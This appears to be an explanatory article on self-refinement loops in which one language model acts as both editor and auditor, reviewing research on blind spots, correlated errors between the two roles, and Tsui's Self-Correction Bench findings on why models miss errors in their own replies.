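# Self-refinement with one language model as editor and auditor, and the blind spots this creates

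## How an editor and auditor loop works

In self-refinement, a language model criticises and revises its own output to improve it. In one common form, the model alternates between two roles. As editor, it writes or rewrites a text. As auditor, it checks the text and returns findings, a score or a verdict, without rewriting anything. The loop ends when the auditor passes the text or after a set number of rounds. Developers have built such loops for program code, slides and prompts, and related pipelines now rewrite medical documents. The suspected weakness is that the auditor, being the same model as the editor, may have a blind spot for the kinds of error the editor tends to make, and so miss them repeatedly.

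A language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. The result depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights, also called parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The context is all the text the model has to work from at that moment, including instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and whatever it has already written. A prompt is the text that a user or a program supplies to start the model off, and it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. *Evoke* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt "without updating any parameters".

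One model can play both roles, depending on the prompt. It acts as an editor when the prompt asks for plainer English, and as an auditor when the prompt supplies the original and the rewrite and asks for a list of discrepancies. Both roles use the same trained weights and differ only in prompt and context. The two "instances" that developers sometimes mention are separate calls to those weights, so a fact the model didn't learn in training is missing from both.

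### The loop step by step

Let S be the source (the original document, facts or instructions that the edited text must be consistent with) and N the maximum number of rounds.

1. Give the model the editor prompt and S. Its output is the draft, D.
2. Give the model the auditor prompt, S and D. Its output is a list of findings, F, and a verdict: pass or fail.
3. If the verdict is pass, release D and stop.
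4. If N audits have taken place, stop without a pass, and either reject D or hand it to a person together with F.
5. Give the model the editor prompt, S, D and F. Its output replaces D. Return to step 2.

Ordinary code passes the text from one model call to the next and applies the stopping rule. The editor may change only the draft, not the source, the auditor's checklist or the verdict. The auditor may not edit anything and influences the text only through its findings.

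The builder decides what each role reads. The editor needs the auditor's findings to act on. Without the source, the auditor can judge only whether the draft reads well and is coherent. Some builders keep everything in one conversation, so the auditor's context includes the editor's instructions and earlier attempts. Others start a new conversation for each audit, giving the auditor the text but not the exchange that produced it.

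Stopping rules also differ. *ACE* (2026), a system that edits slide presentations, scores each edit on how well it followed the instruction and stops when the score reaches 4 or after three rounds. If a loop stops because it reached its round limit, no draft has passed the audit, but some designs release the last one anyway.

Here is an invented example, drug included. The source is a four-sentence instruction:

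> Take one 10 mg tablet every morning with food. Patients over 75 and patients with kidney disease should take half a tablet instead. After a missed dose, do not take two tablets the next day. Contact the clinic in case of dizziness or fainting.

The editor prompt asks for simpler wording with no change of content. The model returns this draft:

> Take one 10 mg tablet each morning with food. If you are over 75, take half a tablet. If you miss a dose, don't double up the next day. Call the clinic if you feel dizzy or if you faint.

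The draft is easier to read, but it omits patients with kidney disease. In round one, the auditor receives both texts with instructions to compare every dose and every condition attached to it. The auditor fails the draft and returns one finding, that the source gives the half dose to two groups and the draft leaves out people with kidney disease. In response, the editor rewrites the second sentence as "If you are over 75 or have kidney disease, take half a tablet." In round two, the auditor compares the texts again, returns no findings and passes the draft.

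An auditor that saw only the draft could not have found this error, because nothing in four fluent sentences about a tablet shows that a fifth fact is missing. The error is realistic. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite British guidelines on injectable medicines. At least one pharmacist found omissions in 30 of 153 subsections, according to the commentary *Beyond GPT-4*.

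### Where the design came from

The best-known early version is the work of Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. Their method has three steps, each with its own prompt: generate, give feedback, refine. With $x$ for the task input, $y_t$ for the draft at round $t$, $fb_t$ for the feedback on it, $M$ for the model and $\|$ for joining texts end to end, the steps are:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

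$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

$M$ is the same model in all three lines. The feedback step receives only the input and the latest draft, while the refining step also receives all earlier drafts and criticisms so that it can avoid repeating mistakes. The prompts contain worked examples of good feedback, which names a specific phrase in the draft and proposes a specific change. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal or after four rounds, whichever comes first, and returns the latest draft.

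Madaan and colleagues tested this loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over the same models answering once. The gains varied widely by task. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, coverage rose from 15 to 45 percent. Its preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but its score in grade-school mathematics barely changed, from 92.9 to 93.1. On several tasks the team used GPT-4 in place of human judges, so part of the gain measured for GPT-4 on those tasks may come from GPT-4 rating its own writing.

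The mathematics result matters most here because it comes from the auditing step. ChatGPT reported that everything looked good on 94 percent of the problems, but it had solved only 74.8 percent on its own. If both figures cover the same problems, about a quarter of the answers were wrong and at most 6 percent drew any criticism, so the feedback step missed at least three quarters of the wrong answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gains grew to 5 points or more. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 mathematics and code optimisation cases in which the loop had failed to improve the first draft. In 33 percent of them, the model located the error incorrectly in its feedback, and in 61 percent it suggested an unsuitable fix. In only 6 percent was the feedback good but applied incorrectly in the refining step.

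Self-Refine has since become a standard baseline. Researchers who use it this way tend to remove task-specific hints from its prompts. For example, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) runs it for up to ten rounds with generic feedback prompts, on the grounds that task-specific information can inflate its results.

*Evoke* comes closer to a full editor and auditor loop. It revises a prompt for a task such as spotting logical fallacies. One instance of GPT-4, the author, rewrites the current prompt using examples of wrong answers given under that prompt and a record of past edits with their scores. Another instance, the reviewer, rates the new prompt from 1 to 10 for clarity and completeness, with access to a record of earlier prompts and their accuracy. A program keeps the highest-rated prompts, runs them on the task, and at the end returns the one with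 the best measured accuracy.

On logical fallacies, the final prompt scored above 80, while a prompt written by people and an earlier automatic method both scored below 20. But the method used known correct answers, not the reviewer's scores, to choose the final prompt. Hu and colleagues do show that the reviewer's scores rise with accuracy. On one task, prompts rated 6 out of 10 reached about 5 percent accuracy and prompts rated 7 reached about 17 percent. The scores ranked better prompts above worse ones, but a fairly high score did not mean that a prompt was accurate.

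*GIER* (Dewri, 2025) replaces worked examples with written criteria. Each criterion describes a fault in general terms, such as straying beyond the theme of the question, and the model has to find the fault in its answer and decide how to fix it. A single revision prompt tells the model to score its last answer from 0 to 10 on every criterion, explain the scores, plan a revision and carry it out. The model therefore criticizes its own work repeatedly, but without separate editor and auditor roles. Dewri ran five rounds and found that most measures had settled by the third.

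On scientific claims, the share of expert-marked evidence that GPT-4.1's answers recovered rose from 63 percent to 85 percent. Half of that gain came from including the criteria in the first prompt, before any revision. On questions about privacy policies, the loop made answers more complete but less precise. The model found more of the relevant sentences but also selected more irrelevant ones, and it answered 33 of 50 unanswerable questions, up from 21. Dewri points out that the method brings in no outside information, and warns of "hallucinated compliance", where the model gives an answer that appears to satisfy the criteria but is wrong.

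### Why builders use one model twice

People use one model for both roles mostly because it is convenient. Before Self-Refine, a system that revised text usually needed human feedback or a refining model trained separately for each subject. A second prompt costs almost nothing by comparison. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o both to rewrite and to score the abstracts of 651 surgical trials, at about $0.12 per abstract. Their pipeline rewrote and rescored each abstract but did not repeat until it passed, so it was not a full loop. Using one model also means dealing with one supplier and one contract, learning only one model's failures, and sending confidential documents to one company instead of two.

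Humans could do the checking instead, but they are slow. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had to maintain consistency across eight interlinked instruction files totaling more than 7,000 lines. Calboreanu argues that human reviewers cannot keep up with weekly updates at that scale.

A better reason to use the same model is that a different one may be a worse checker. Madaan and colleagues tried their loop on Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, and it could not reliably produce feedback in the required format. When Calboreanu planted five errors in a small set of test files, one of Google's smaller models missed the most serious error in every run, while the larger Gemini caught it every time. A builder who already edits with the strongest model available has nothing stronger to audit with, and must choose between an auditor that shares the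 editor's weaknesses and one that has different weaknesses.

### Two neighbouring designs

A model can also correct itself within one answer. Recent models often write out their reasoning first, and may reject a line partway through and try again. This happens in a single context and produces no separate verdict that a program could use to hold back a text. The distinction between this and an editor and auditor loop is not sharp, as Dewri concedes, since a long enough stretch of reasoning can have much the same effect as an explicit round of criticism.

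Other systems use a different model as the reviewer. *Sports Agent* (2026), a system that answers questions about data and revises its own components, has an independent model pass or fail each proposed edit. A program then runs the old and new versions side by side, and the system accepts only edits that pass both checks. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) also used different models to audit each model's work, but cautioned that "independently developed models can share biases". *WinSyn* (2026), which generates test questions for business software, falls between self-review and review by a different model. It gives the critic and generator separate prompts, and separate calls where possible, so that a model is less likely to endorse its own output. A deterministic validator, which is program code rather than a model, then makes the final decision.

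### The meaning of a pass

Most same-model loops have no such validator and rely entirely on the auditor's verdict. Pass rates are then weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because repeating the loop until a draft passes can raise the rate even if the drafts get no better. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), a Creator drafts structured arguments and a Reviewer accepts or rejects them. The acceptance rate rose from 34.6 percent at first to 91.3 percent after refinement, mostly within five rounds. The drafts may well have improved, as a manual check of a subset found. But a reviewer that ignored the text and accepted 34.6 percent of drafts at random would also have accepted about 88 percent of them within five tries.

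A pass also covers only the criteria in the auditor prompt. In the surgical abstracts, GPT-4o's scores for its own 250-word rewrites averaged 16.46 out of 25, against 9.06 for the originals. Those scores measure whether an abstract reports the required items, and Abiola and colleagues note that a high-scoring abstract could still misstate the trial's findings. They had tested the scoring against experts on 20 published abstracts, but not on GPT-4o's rewrites. They call for independent scoring to remove the "residual circularity".

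Calboreanu's audit shows that a serious error can turn up late. Claude-family models wrote the eight instruction files, and models of the same family audited them over nine rounds, with fixes between rounds. The rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, and the audit stopped after the round that found none. The counts are uneven partly because the early rounds checked one file at a time and the later ones checked all eight together. The most consequential of the 51 defects was the only one found in round eight. One part of the system sent out a field under one name, and the next part expected it under another. Calboreanu now recommends two clean passes in a row before stopping.

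Suppose the auditor of the tablet instruction had returned no findings in round one. The loop would have stopped a round earlier with the same verdict, pass, and patients with kidney disease would have read that they should take a full tablet. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the auditor caught the error or missed it.

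## What a blind spot is, and how it differs from a chance miss

One way to test a pass is to repeat the audit on the same text. A language model's output usually varies from call to call, so an auditor that overlooked the missing kidney patients in one run might report them in the next. Such an error is a chance miss, and further audits will probably find it. A blind spot is a kind of error that the auditor misses again and again, so repeating the audit does not help.

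### What repetition does

Suppose an auditor never catches a share $s$ of the defects in a set of texts, and misses each of the others with probability $r$ in any one audit. If the audits are independent and nobody edits the texts in between, the share of defects still undetected after $n$ audits is

$$s + (1 - s)\,r^n$$

Each additional audit shrinks the second term but does not change the first. For example, two auditors could both miss 30 percent of defects in a single audit. Auditor A has no blind spots ($s = 0$, $r = 0.3$). Auditor B never catches 20 percent of the defects and misses 12.5 percent of the rest in a single audit ($s = 0.2$, $r = 0.125$).

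| Audits | Still undetected, auditor A | Still undetected, auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

We cannot distinguish the two from one audit. After three audits of texts with 1,000 defects, A has still missed 27 and B about 200, and nearly all of B's are blind spots.

Real errors vary in how easily they get past the auditor, rather than falling into two groups. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives every error its own probability $\alpha$ of getting past the auditor, so the share surviving $n$ audits is the average of $\alpha^n$. The formula above is the special case in which $\alpha$ is always either 1 or $r$. Early audits remove mostly the easy errors, leaving later audits with the ones the auditor is more likely to miss. In one of Han's worked examples, half the drafts are wrong and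 the auditor misses 30 percent of errors on average. A builder who treats five checks as independent would expect 0.24 percent of the accepted drafts to be wrong, but with errors of varying difficulty the figure is 4.7 percent. If the auditor never catches a fifth of the errors, as with auditor B, at least one accepted draft in six is wrong however many checks the builder adds, even if the auditor never rejects a correct draft. Han's results come from theory and simulation, without data from a real auditor.

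It is also hard to show that an auditor never catches a particular error. Han simulated one auditor that always accepted a tenth of the errors and another that accepted the same tenth 97 percent of the time. With five verdicts per error, their records looked almost the same, and it took fifty to tell them apart. A claim about a blind spot should therefore state how many audits support it.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) has the kind of data the formula needs, although its task involved checking without an editor. The researchers planted errors in short chains of reasoning about pictures and had each chain checked in five independent calls. Every call caught the contradictions, but only 28.4 percent of calls caught an omission. If all omissions had been equally hard to catch, five calls should have caught about 81 percent of them at least once, but they caught 42 percent. Fitting the formula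 to the 28.4 and 42 percent figures gives $s$ of about 0.58 and $r$ of about 0.33, so more than half the omissions were ones that repeating the check would not catch, at least within five calls.

Misses can also be as stable as catches when models check program code. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had Claude models scan ten small applications for security flaws, five times each with the same prompt. In one configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 found the same 25 flaws from the reference list in every run. Its recall (the share of listed flaws it found) was 68 percent, so it also missed the same flaws every time. In Calboreanu's test with five planted errors, xAI's Grok missed an outdated reference in all three runs, while Claude missed a mismatch between two files in one run of three. Grok's miss looks like a blind spot and Claude's like a chance miss, though an auditor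 that catches an error half the time would still miss it in all three runs one time in eight.

The formula applies only if the text stays the same. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, ran a pipeline in which GPT-5.4 answered questions about heart disease and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against European guidelines. A single run flagged 36 to 41 percent of the errors that the study confirmed, and three runs together flagged 71 to 80 percent. The pipeline wrote a new answer for each run, so an error that one run failed to flag may have been absent from that run's answer rather than missed by the checker. An editor and auditor loop has the same problem, because the editor changes the text between audits.

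### Correlated error

An auditor's blind spot does damage only where the editor makes the errors that the auditor misses. An auditor that never notices misspelled drug names does no harm if the editor never misspells them. The damage in a loop therefore depends on how much the editor's errors overlap with those the auditor misses.

Let $E$ be the event that the editor gets an item wrong, and $A$ the event that the auditor misjudges it, by accepting a wrong item or rejecting a correct one. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product of the separate rates:

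$$P(E \text{ and } A) = P(E)\,P(A)$$

The errors are correlated when both roles fail on the same statement more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose an edited document contains 1,000 statements, of which the editor gets 100 wrong and the auditor misjudges 100. If the failures are independent, they coincide on 10 statements. The auditor then passes 810 correct statements and 10 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10 percent in the document to 1.2 percent in what it passes. Now suppose that 60 of the auditor's misjudgements fall on the editor's errors. The auditor is still right about 90 percent of the statements, but it passes 860 correct ones and 60 wrong ones, so the error rate falls only to 6.5 percent.

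For this reason, agreement between the roles is weak evidence that a text is correct. In *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a theoretical paper that has not been peer reviewed, Brilliant (2026) derives that a pass can multiply the odds that a text is correct by at most 1 divided by the share of wrong texts that the auditor passes. In the example, the maximum factor is 10 for the independent auditor and about 1.7 for the correlated one. If an auditor passes 99 percent of wrong texts, its pass raises the odds by at most about 1 percent.

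Further passes from the same auditor may add little. Someone who counts five passes as five independent confirmations will grow very confident, but if the error lies in a blind spot, the auditor was certain to miss it all five times. Brilliant's proof of this assumes that the verdict depends only on the text and on a weakness the two roles share. As Brilliant points out, the assumption fails when the auditor has outside information, such as the result of running the program it is checking.

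### Four possible causes

The model may miss an error in its own output that it would catch in someone else's text. The Self-Correction Bench, a set of tests, measures this effect. The model may also overrate its own text and give it a passing score despite a fault it could have marked down. The editor and auditor may lack the same knowledge or follow the same faulty instruction, so the auditor checks the draft against the mistake that produced it. Or the builder may not have shown the auditor what it needed, such as the source or a second file.

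When an auditor misses a fault because it wasn't given the necessary material, the miss is easy to mistake for a weakness of the model. In Calboreanu's nine-round audit, the auditor found all five mismatches between files in round four or later, after it had begun to receive several files at once. *InterA11y* (2026) examined why language models missed faults when checking the accessibility of websites. Most of the misses came from missing evidence or from criteria that the prompt left out, and only a small portion came from the model.

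Incomplete material can be worse than none. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to check whether an answer cited an internet standard that was still in force. Every model saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations from these texts alone. When the prompt also quoted an official-looking record that lacked the replacement and so listed the old standard as in force, Gemini caught 1 of the same 24. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. When warned that the record was incomplete, these three models recovered most of the lost catches but also raised some false alarms. The models could do the task, so a tester who had tried only the version with the faulty record would have misread the cause of the misses.

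### Measuring a blind spot

A tester who plants defects in a text knows how many there are to find. *To Err Is Human (2025)* used 90 planted defects to estimate how much a language model misses when it checks published AI papers, and the model found 60 percent of them. To estimate false alarms, people checked 316 mistakes that the model had reported in the unaltered papers and confirmed 263. Both measurements are needed to show whether an auditor can tell good text from bad.

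The weakness of the method is that planted errors may be unlike natural ones, and can be too easy to find. For *FLAWS* (2025), language models inserted errors into scientific papers, and a filter removed those that a model could readily identify. Only 39 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's insertions and 7 percent of GPT-5's remained. The measured catch rate also depends on how blatant the planted errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. As Han argues, a loop should be tested on the editor's own errors, because an auditor can do well on random mistakes and badly on the ones its editor tends to make. Such errors are harder to collect, since someone has to find them first.

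Repeated audits separate blind spots from chance misses, but only roughly when there are few runs. Pooling the findings also adds false alarms. In the security scans by Tal and colleagues, the models made 161 distinct reports that matched nothing on the reference list, and half of them appeared in only one of five runs.

A tester can check whether a miss depends on the error being the model's own by presenting the same error once as the model's work and once as someone else's. Brilliant cites experiments by Tsui in which models corrected errors from outside sources but did not correct identical errors in their own output. The comparison gives no information about errors that the model misses under both labels. It can also change more than the authorship, because moving text from the model's turn to the user's turn changes its position in the conversation.

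Auditing the same text with a second model shows which errors only one of the models misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 Korean-language pieces of code, tutorials and talk scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and then seeded with 150 errors. One review by Claude in a fresh conversation found 56 of the errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. The two reviews missed 65 of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 54 (94/150 × 86/150 × 150), so the misses were somewhat correlated, perhaps only because some errors are hard for any model to find.

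GPT-5.4 found 29 errors that Claude had missed. Song uses "blind spots" in a narrower sense, to mean errors of this kind, though some may be chance misses that Claude would have caught on a second try. The method's main limit is that changing the model changes ability as well as weights. One review by each model found a total of 85 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude, but Song could not show that the mixed pair beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. The counts are approximate because an automatic matcher could credit a finding merely for pointing to the right line. Strong models can still differ a good deal in their mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the wrong verdicts of three leading models and found an average overlap of only 16 to 21 percent.

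Human judgement is the most direct standard and takes the most labour. Masimov and colleagues checked all 606 flags from the first pass of their cardiology pipeline by hand and confirmed 284 as real errors, a little under half. Checking flags cannot reveal missed errors, so a practising internist also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five that were wrong. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. After correcting for how they drew the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 6.7 percent.

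Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, that rate gives about 450 errors. If both counts cover the same first-pass claims, as they appear to, the checker accepted more errors than the 284 it caught. But a hundred expert judgements are too few to be sure, and the true share of errors it missed could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters.

Computed checks take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they cover only the errors that somebody has written a rule for. The reference list for the security scans came from a program sold by Snyk, the company behind the study. In one application, all 25 model runs reported a database flaw that was missing from the list, and Tal and colleagues concluded that the program had probably failed to detect a real flaw. Anyone who assumed the list was complete would have counted those 25 reports as false alarms.

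### An auditor that needs a checklist

Some auditors miss an error every time they are told only to look for mistakes, but find it when a checklist mentions it. It isn't obvious whether this should count as a blind spot, since the model can evidently detect the error.

Changing the prompt can greatly increase the share of errors a model finds. *Critical or Compliant?* compared three prompts for finding omissions in reasoning. A generic prompt caught 31 percent of them, and a prompt that listed the possible types of error caught 79 percent, both with a false alarm rate of 20 percent. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a prompt that asked for verification raised the share of manuscript errors that two models found from 12.1 to 22.2 percent, which still left most of the errors undetected.

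If an auditor misses an error every time it runs a general prompt but finds it when a checklist names it, the error is a blind spot under the general prompt. Changing the prompt creates a different audit, so a blind spot belongs to a combination of weights, prompt and context, and anyone reporting one should state which prompt the auditor had. The checklist result also shows that the auditor has the knowledge to recognise the error, which rules out a lack of that knowledge as the cause.

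A model may report whatever errors the prompt suggests, so reporting the named error isn't enough to count as success. When *Critical or Compliant?* used a prompt aimed at omissions, the catch rate rose to 90 percent, but the model also reported errors in half of the sound chains. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o found one error in a text when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt told it to expect six, it reported exactly six, and the additions included the spacing around punctuation marks. A checklist should get credit only if the auditor doesn't report the error in matched texts that don't contain it. Shah and colleagues built such a control by pairing each outdated citation with the same answer dated before the replacement, when the citation was still correct.

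A checklist also has to name the right errors in advance. The auditor of the tablet instruction was asked to compare only doses and their conditions. That task would not have led it to notice if the draft had told patients who faint to call a pharmacist instead of the clinic.

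## Missing an error because it is the model's own

A language model may overlook an error in its own text because of where the error appears in the conversation. Chat software labels each turn with a role, such as user or assistant, and the model's earlier text is under the assistant label. If models rarely correct text under that label, an auditor working in the editor's conversation will miss errors that it has the knowledge to catch. Moving the draft out of the assistant turn should then let the auditor catch them.

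### Early doubts about self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again, without telling them which answers were wrong. After two rounds, accuracy had fallen for every model on every test. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent and Llama-2 from 62.0 to 36.5. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

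Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. GPT-3.5's score in mathematics rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent with this help, but fell to 74.7 percent without it. Weak first prompts explained other gains. Madaan and colleagues had reported a large improvement on the task of writing a sentence from a long list of concepts. When Huang and colleagues wrote a fuller first prompt for this task, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and the revision loop lowered the score to 75.1.

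Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and came to a similar view. They found no reliable evidence that a model improves its answers on general tasks when a prompt is its only source of feedback. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to the method, such as those where the model can check parts of the answer one by one. Correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program, and after additional training on large amounts of correction data. They identified the bottleneck as producing the feedback, which is the auditor's job in an editor and auditor loop.

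These results did not establish why a model fails to correct an error. It may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. A stronger model would help in the first case, whereas a change in training or prompting might be enough in the second.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) describes a test designed to distinguish these two explanations. Each item pairs a question with a wrong answer. In the external condition, the wrong answer is in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. In the internal condition, the same words begin the model's reply, as if the model had written them, and the model continues from there. In one example, the question is the sum of 1 and 1, and the wrong answer is 3. The model corrects the 3 in the user's message, but when the 3 is in its own reply, it ends its turn without correcting it.

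The items come from three datasets:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions, into each of which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with mistakes that a language model really made, though not the model under test.

Let $c_{\text{ext}}$ be the share of items on which a model reaches the correct final answer when the error is in the user's message, and $c_{\text{int}}$ the share when the same error is in its own reply. Tsui's measure is

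$$B = 1 - \frac{c_{\text{int}}}{c_{\text{ext}}}$$

and it counts as zero if the model corrects nothing in the external condition. A model that corrects 80 percent of external errors and 28.4 percent of internal ones has $B = 1 - 0.284/0.80 = 0.645$. It loses 64.5 percent of its successes when the error moves into its own turn.

Tsui calls $B$ the self-correction blind spot. It compares correction rates in two positions and does not directly measure whether an auditor would miss the same error on every attempt. Because it is a ratio, it can be large even when the model corrects few errors in either position. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1 percent of external errors and 2.0 percent of internal ones, so a gap of 16 points gives a blind spot of 89 percent.

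The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models, which either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode switched off. The table below gives the average rates of correct final answers. Its last column gives the result when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the model's error.

| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Model's reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
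| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6 percent of the errors in its own reply and Qwen3-14B only 0.4 percent. Most closed models don't let outsiders write the beginning of a reply, but Tsui could test two from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest dataset. It could clearly answer those questions, since it corrected 99.7 percent of the user's errors, but it corrected only 42.7 percent of its own. On tests of logical deduction and keeping track of shuffled objects, four of the open models had an average blind spot of 62.8 percent.

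This is good evidence that models can fail to correct an error even when they know how. It is weaker evidence about auditors, because neither condition asks the model to check anything. In the external condition the model has to reply to the user, while in the internal condition it can just stop. An auditor has explicit instructions to look for errors and must always return a verdict, so the 64.5 percent figure doesn't estimate how often an auditor would miss its own errors. Tsui claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship, because the error's position changes along with its label.

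### Why the position might matter

Tsui traces the effect to the examples that developers use to train models to follow instructions. People who write or rate these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples seldom show a writer making a mistake and then catching it. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "However". In five widely used collections, the median example had none, and 95 percent of examples had at most one. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

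Adding "Wait" to the end of the erroneous reply reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training, which suggests that the model already had the ability to correct its own errors. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The method works because the model has to continue from the added word, and a correction is likely to follow "Wait". A separate auditor doesn't continue the editor's text, so a builder can't apply the method to it in this form.

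Training had a similar effect. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0 percent on average, even though over 98 percent of the examples were not about mathematics. On GSM8K-SC, the model's success rate on errors in its own reply rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent. But its success rate on the user's errors fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent, and also fell on the trivial questions. Since $B$ is based on the ratio of these two rates, part of the blind spot's reduction on those two datasets comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors.

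Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded these at the last piece of the erroneous text in both conditions and averaged the difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\text{int}}^{(i)} - h_{\text{ext}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $h_{\text{int}}^{(i)}$ is the activation for item $i$ when the error is in the model's turn, and $h_{\text{ext}}^{(i)}$ is the activation when it is in the user's turn. Tsui calls $d$ the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model processes its own error should make it treat the error more like a user's. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three times $d$ raised correct answers on GSM8K-SC from 1.9 to 25.8 percent, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left them at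 1.9 percent. A direction computed on GSM8K-SC also worked for Llama on the other two datasets, so it seems to reflect the role and not the mathematics.

The role is only part of the explanation. Even at the strongest setting, the change brought Llama to 31.4 percent, about half its rate for external errors. "Wait" improved correction substantially but barely moved the activations along $d$, so it must work mostly in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that the methods for improving self-correction don't formally explain why producing text should suppress detection of the error in it.

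### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, learn from text with many second thoughts. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning the model did slightly better with errors in its own turn. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 had a blind spot of 11 percent on the trivial questions and minus 3 and minus 5 percent on the two mathematics datasets. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training still had a blind spot of 49 percent on the trivial questions.

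The Qwen3 models give the clearest comparison, because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. With reasoning off and the error in its own reply, Qwen3-32B reached the correct answer on 4.5 percent of items, averaged over the datasets. It reached 79.3 percent when Tsui added "Wait", and 89.4 percent with reasoning on. Turning off the auditor's reasoning to save money may therefore remove much of its ability to correct errors in its own text.

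The main change since 2023 is that many models now reconsider their answers as they work. The models that Huang and colleagues tested answered quickly and reconsidered only when prompted. Tsui's results show that models that reconsider as they go can correct inserted errors in short problems without any outside signal, so the older finding no longer holds for language models in general. It may still hold for errors in a reasoning model's finished draft, because the model has already failed to correct them while reconsidering.

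### Errors that the models had made themselves

All of these figures come from errors that Tsui placed in the model's turn. Results are much less encouraging for the errors an editor makes itself, which are the ones a self-refinement loop has to handle.

Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made in mathematics and factual answers, then gave each model its own mistakes back in a user's message. The models had left all of these errors uncorrected the first time, so their success rate without the user's message was zero by construction. When the errors appeared in the user's message, the models reached the correct answer in 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task (about 74 of 988 errors, calculated from the percentages). Leaving out two collections of olympiad-level problems raised the rates in one of the mathematics tests, but only to 10.5 to 12.5 percent.

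A selection effect probably explains much of the difference between these rates and those for inserted errors. GPT-4.1 inserted errors into problems that the tested models could usually solve, so a model could ignore the faulty solution and solve the problem from scratch. A model's own errors come from problems it has already got wrong, so a fresh attempt is likely to fail again. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2 percent of the user's errors on GSM8K-SC, but only 9.9 percent of its own errors from a mixed set of mathematics problems.

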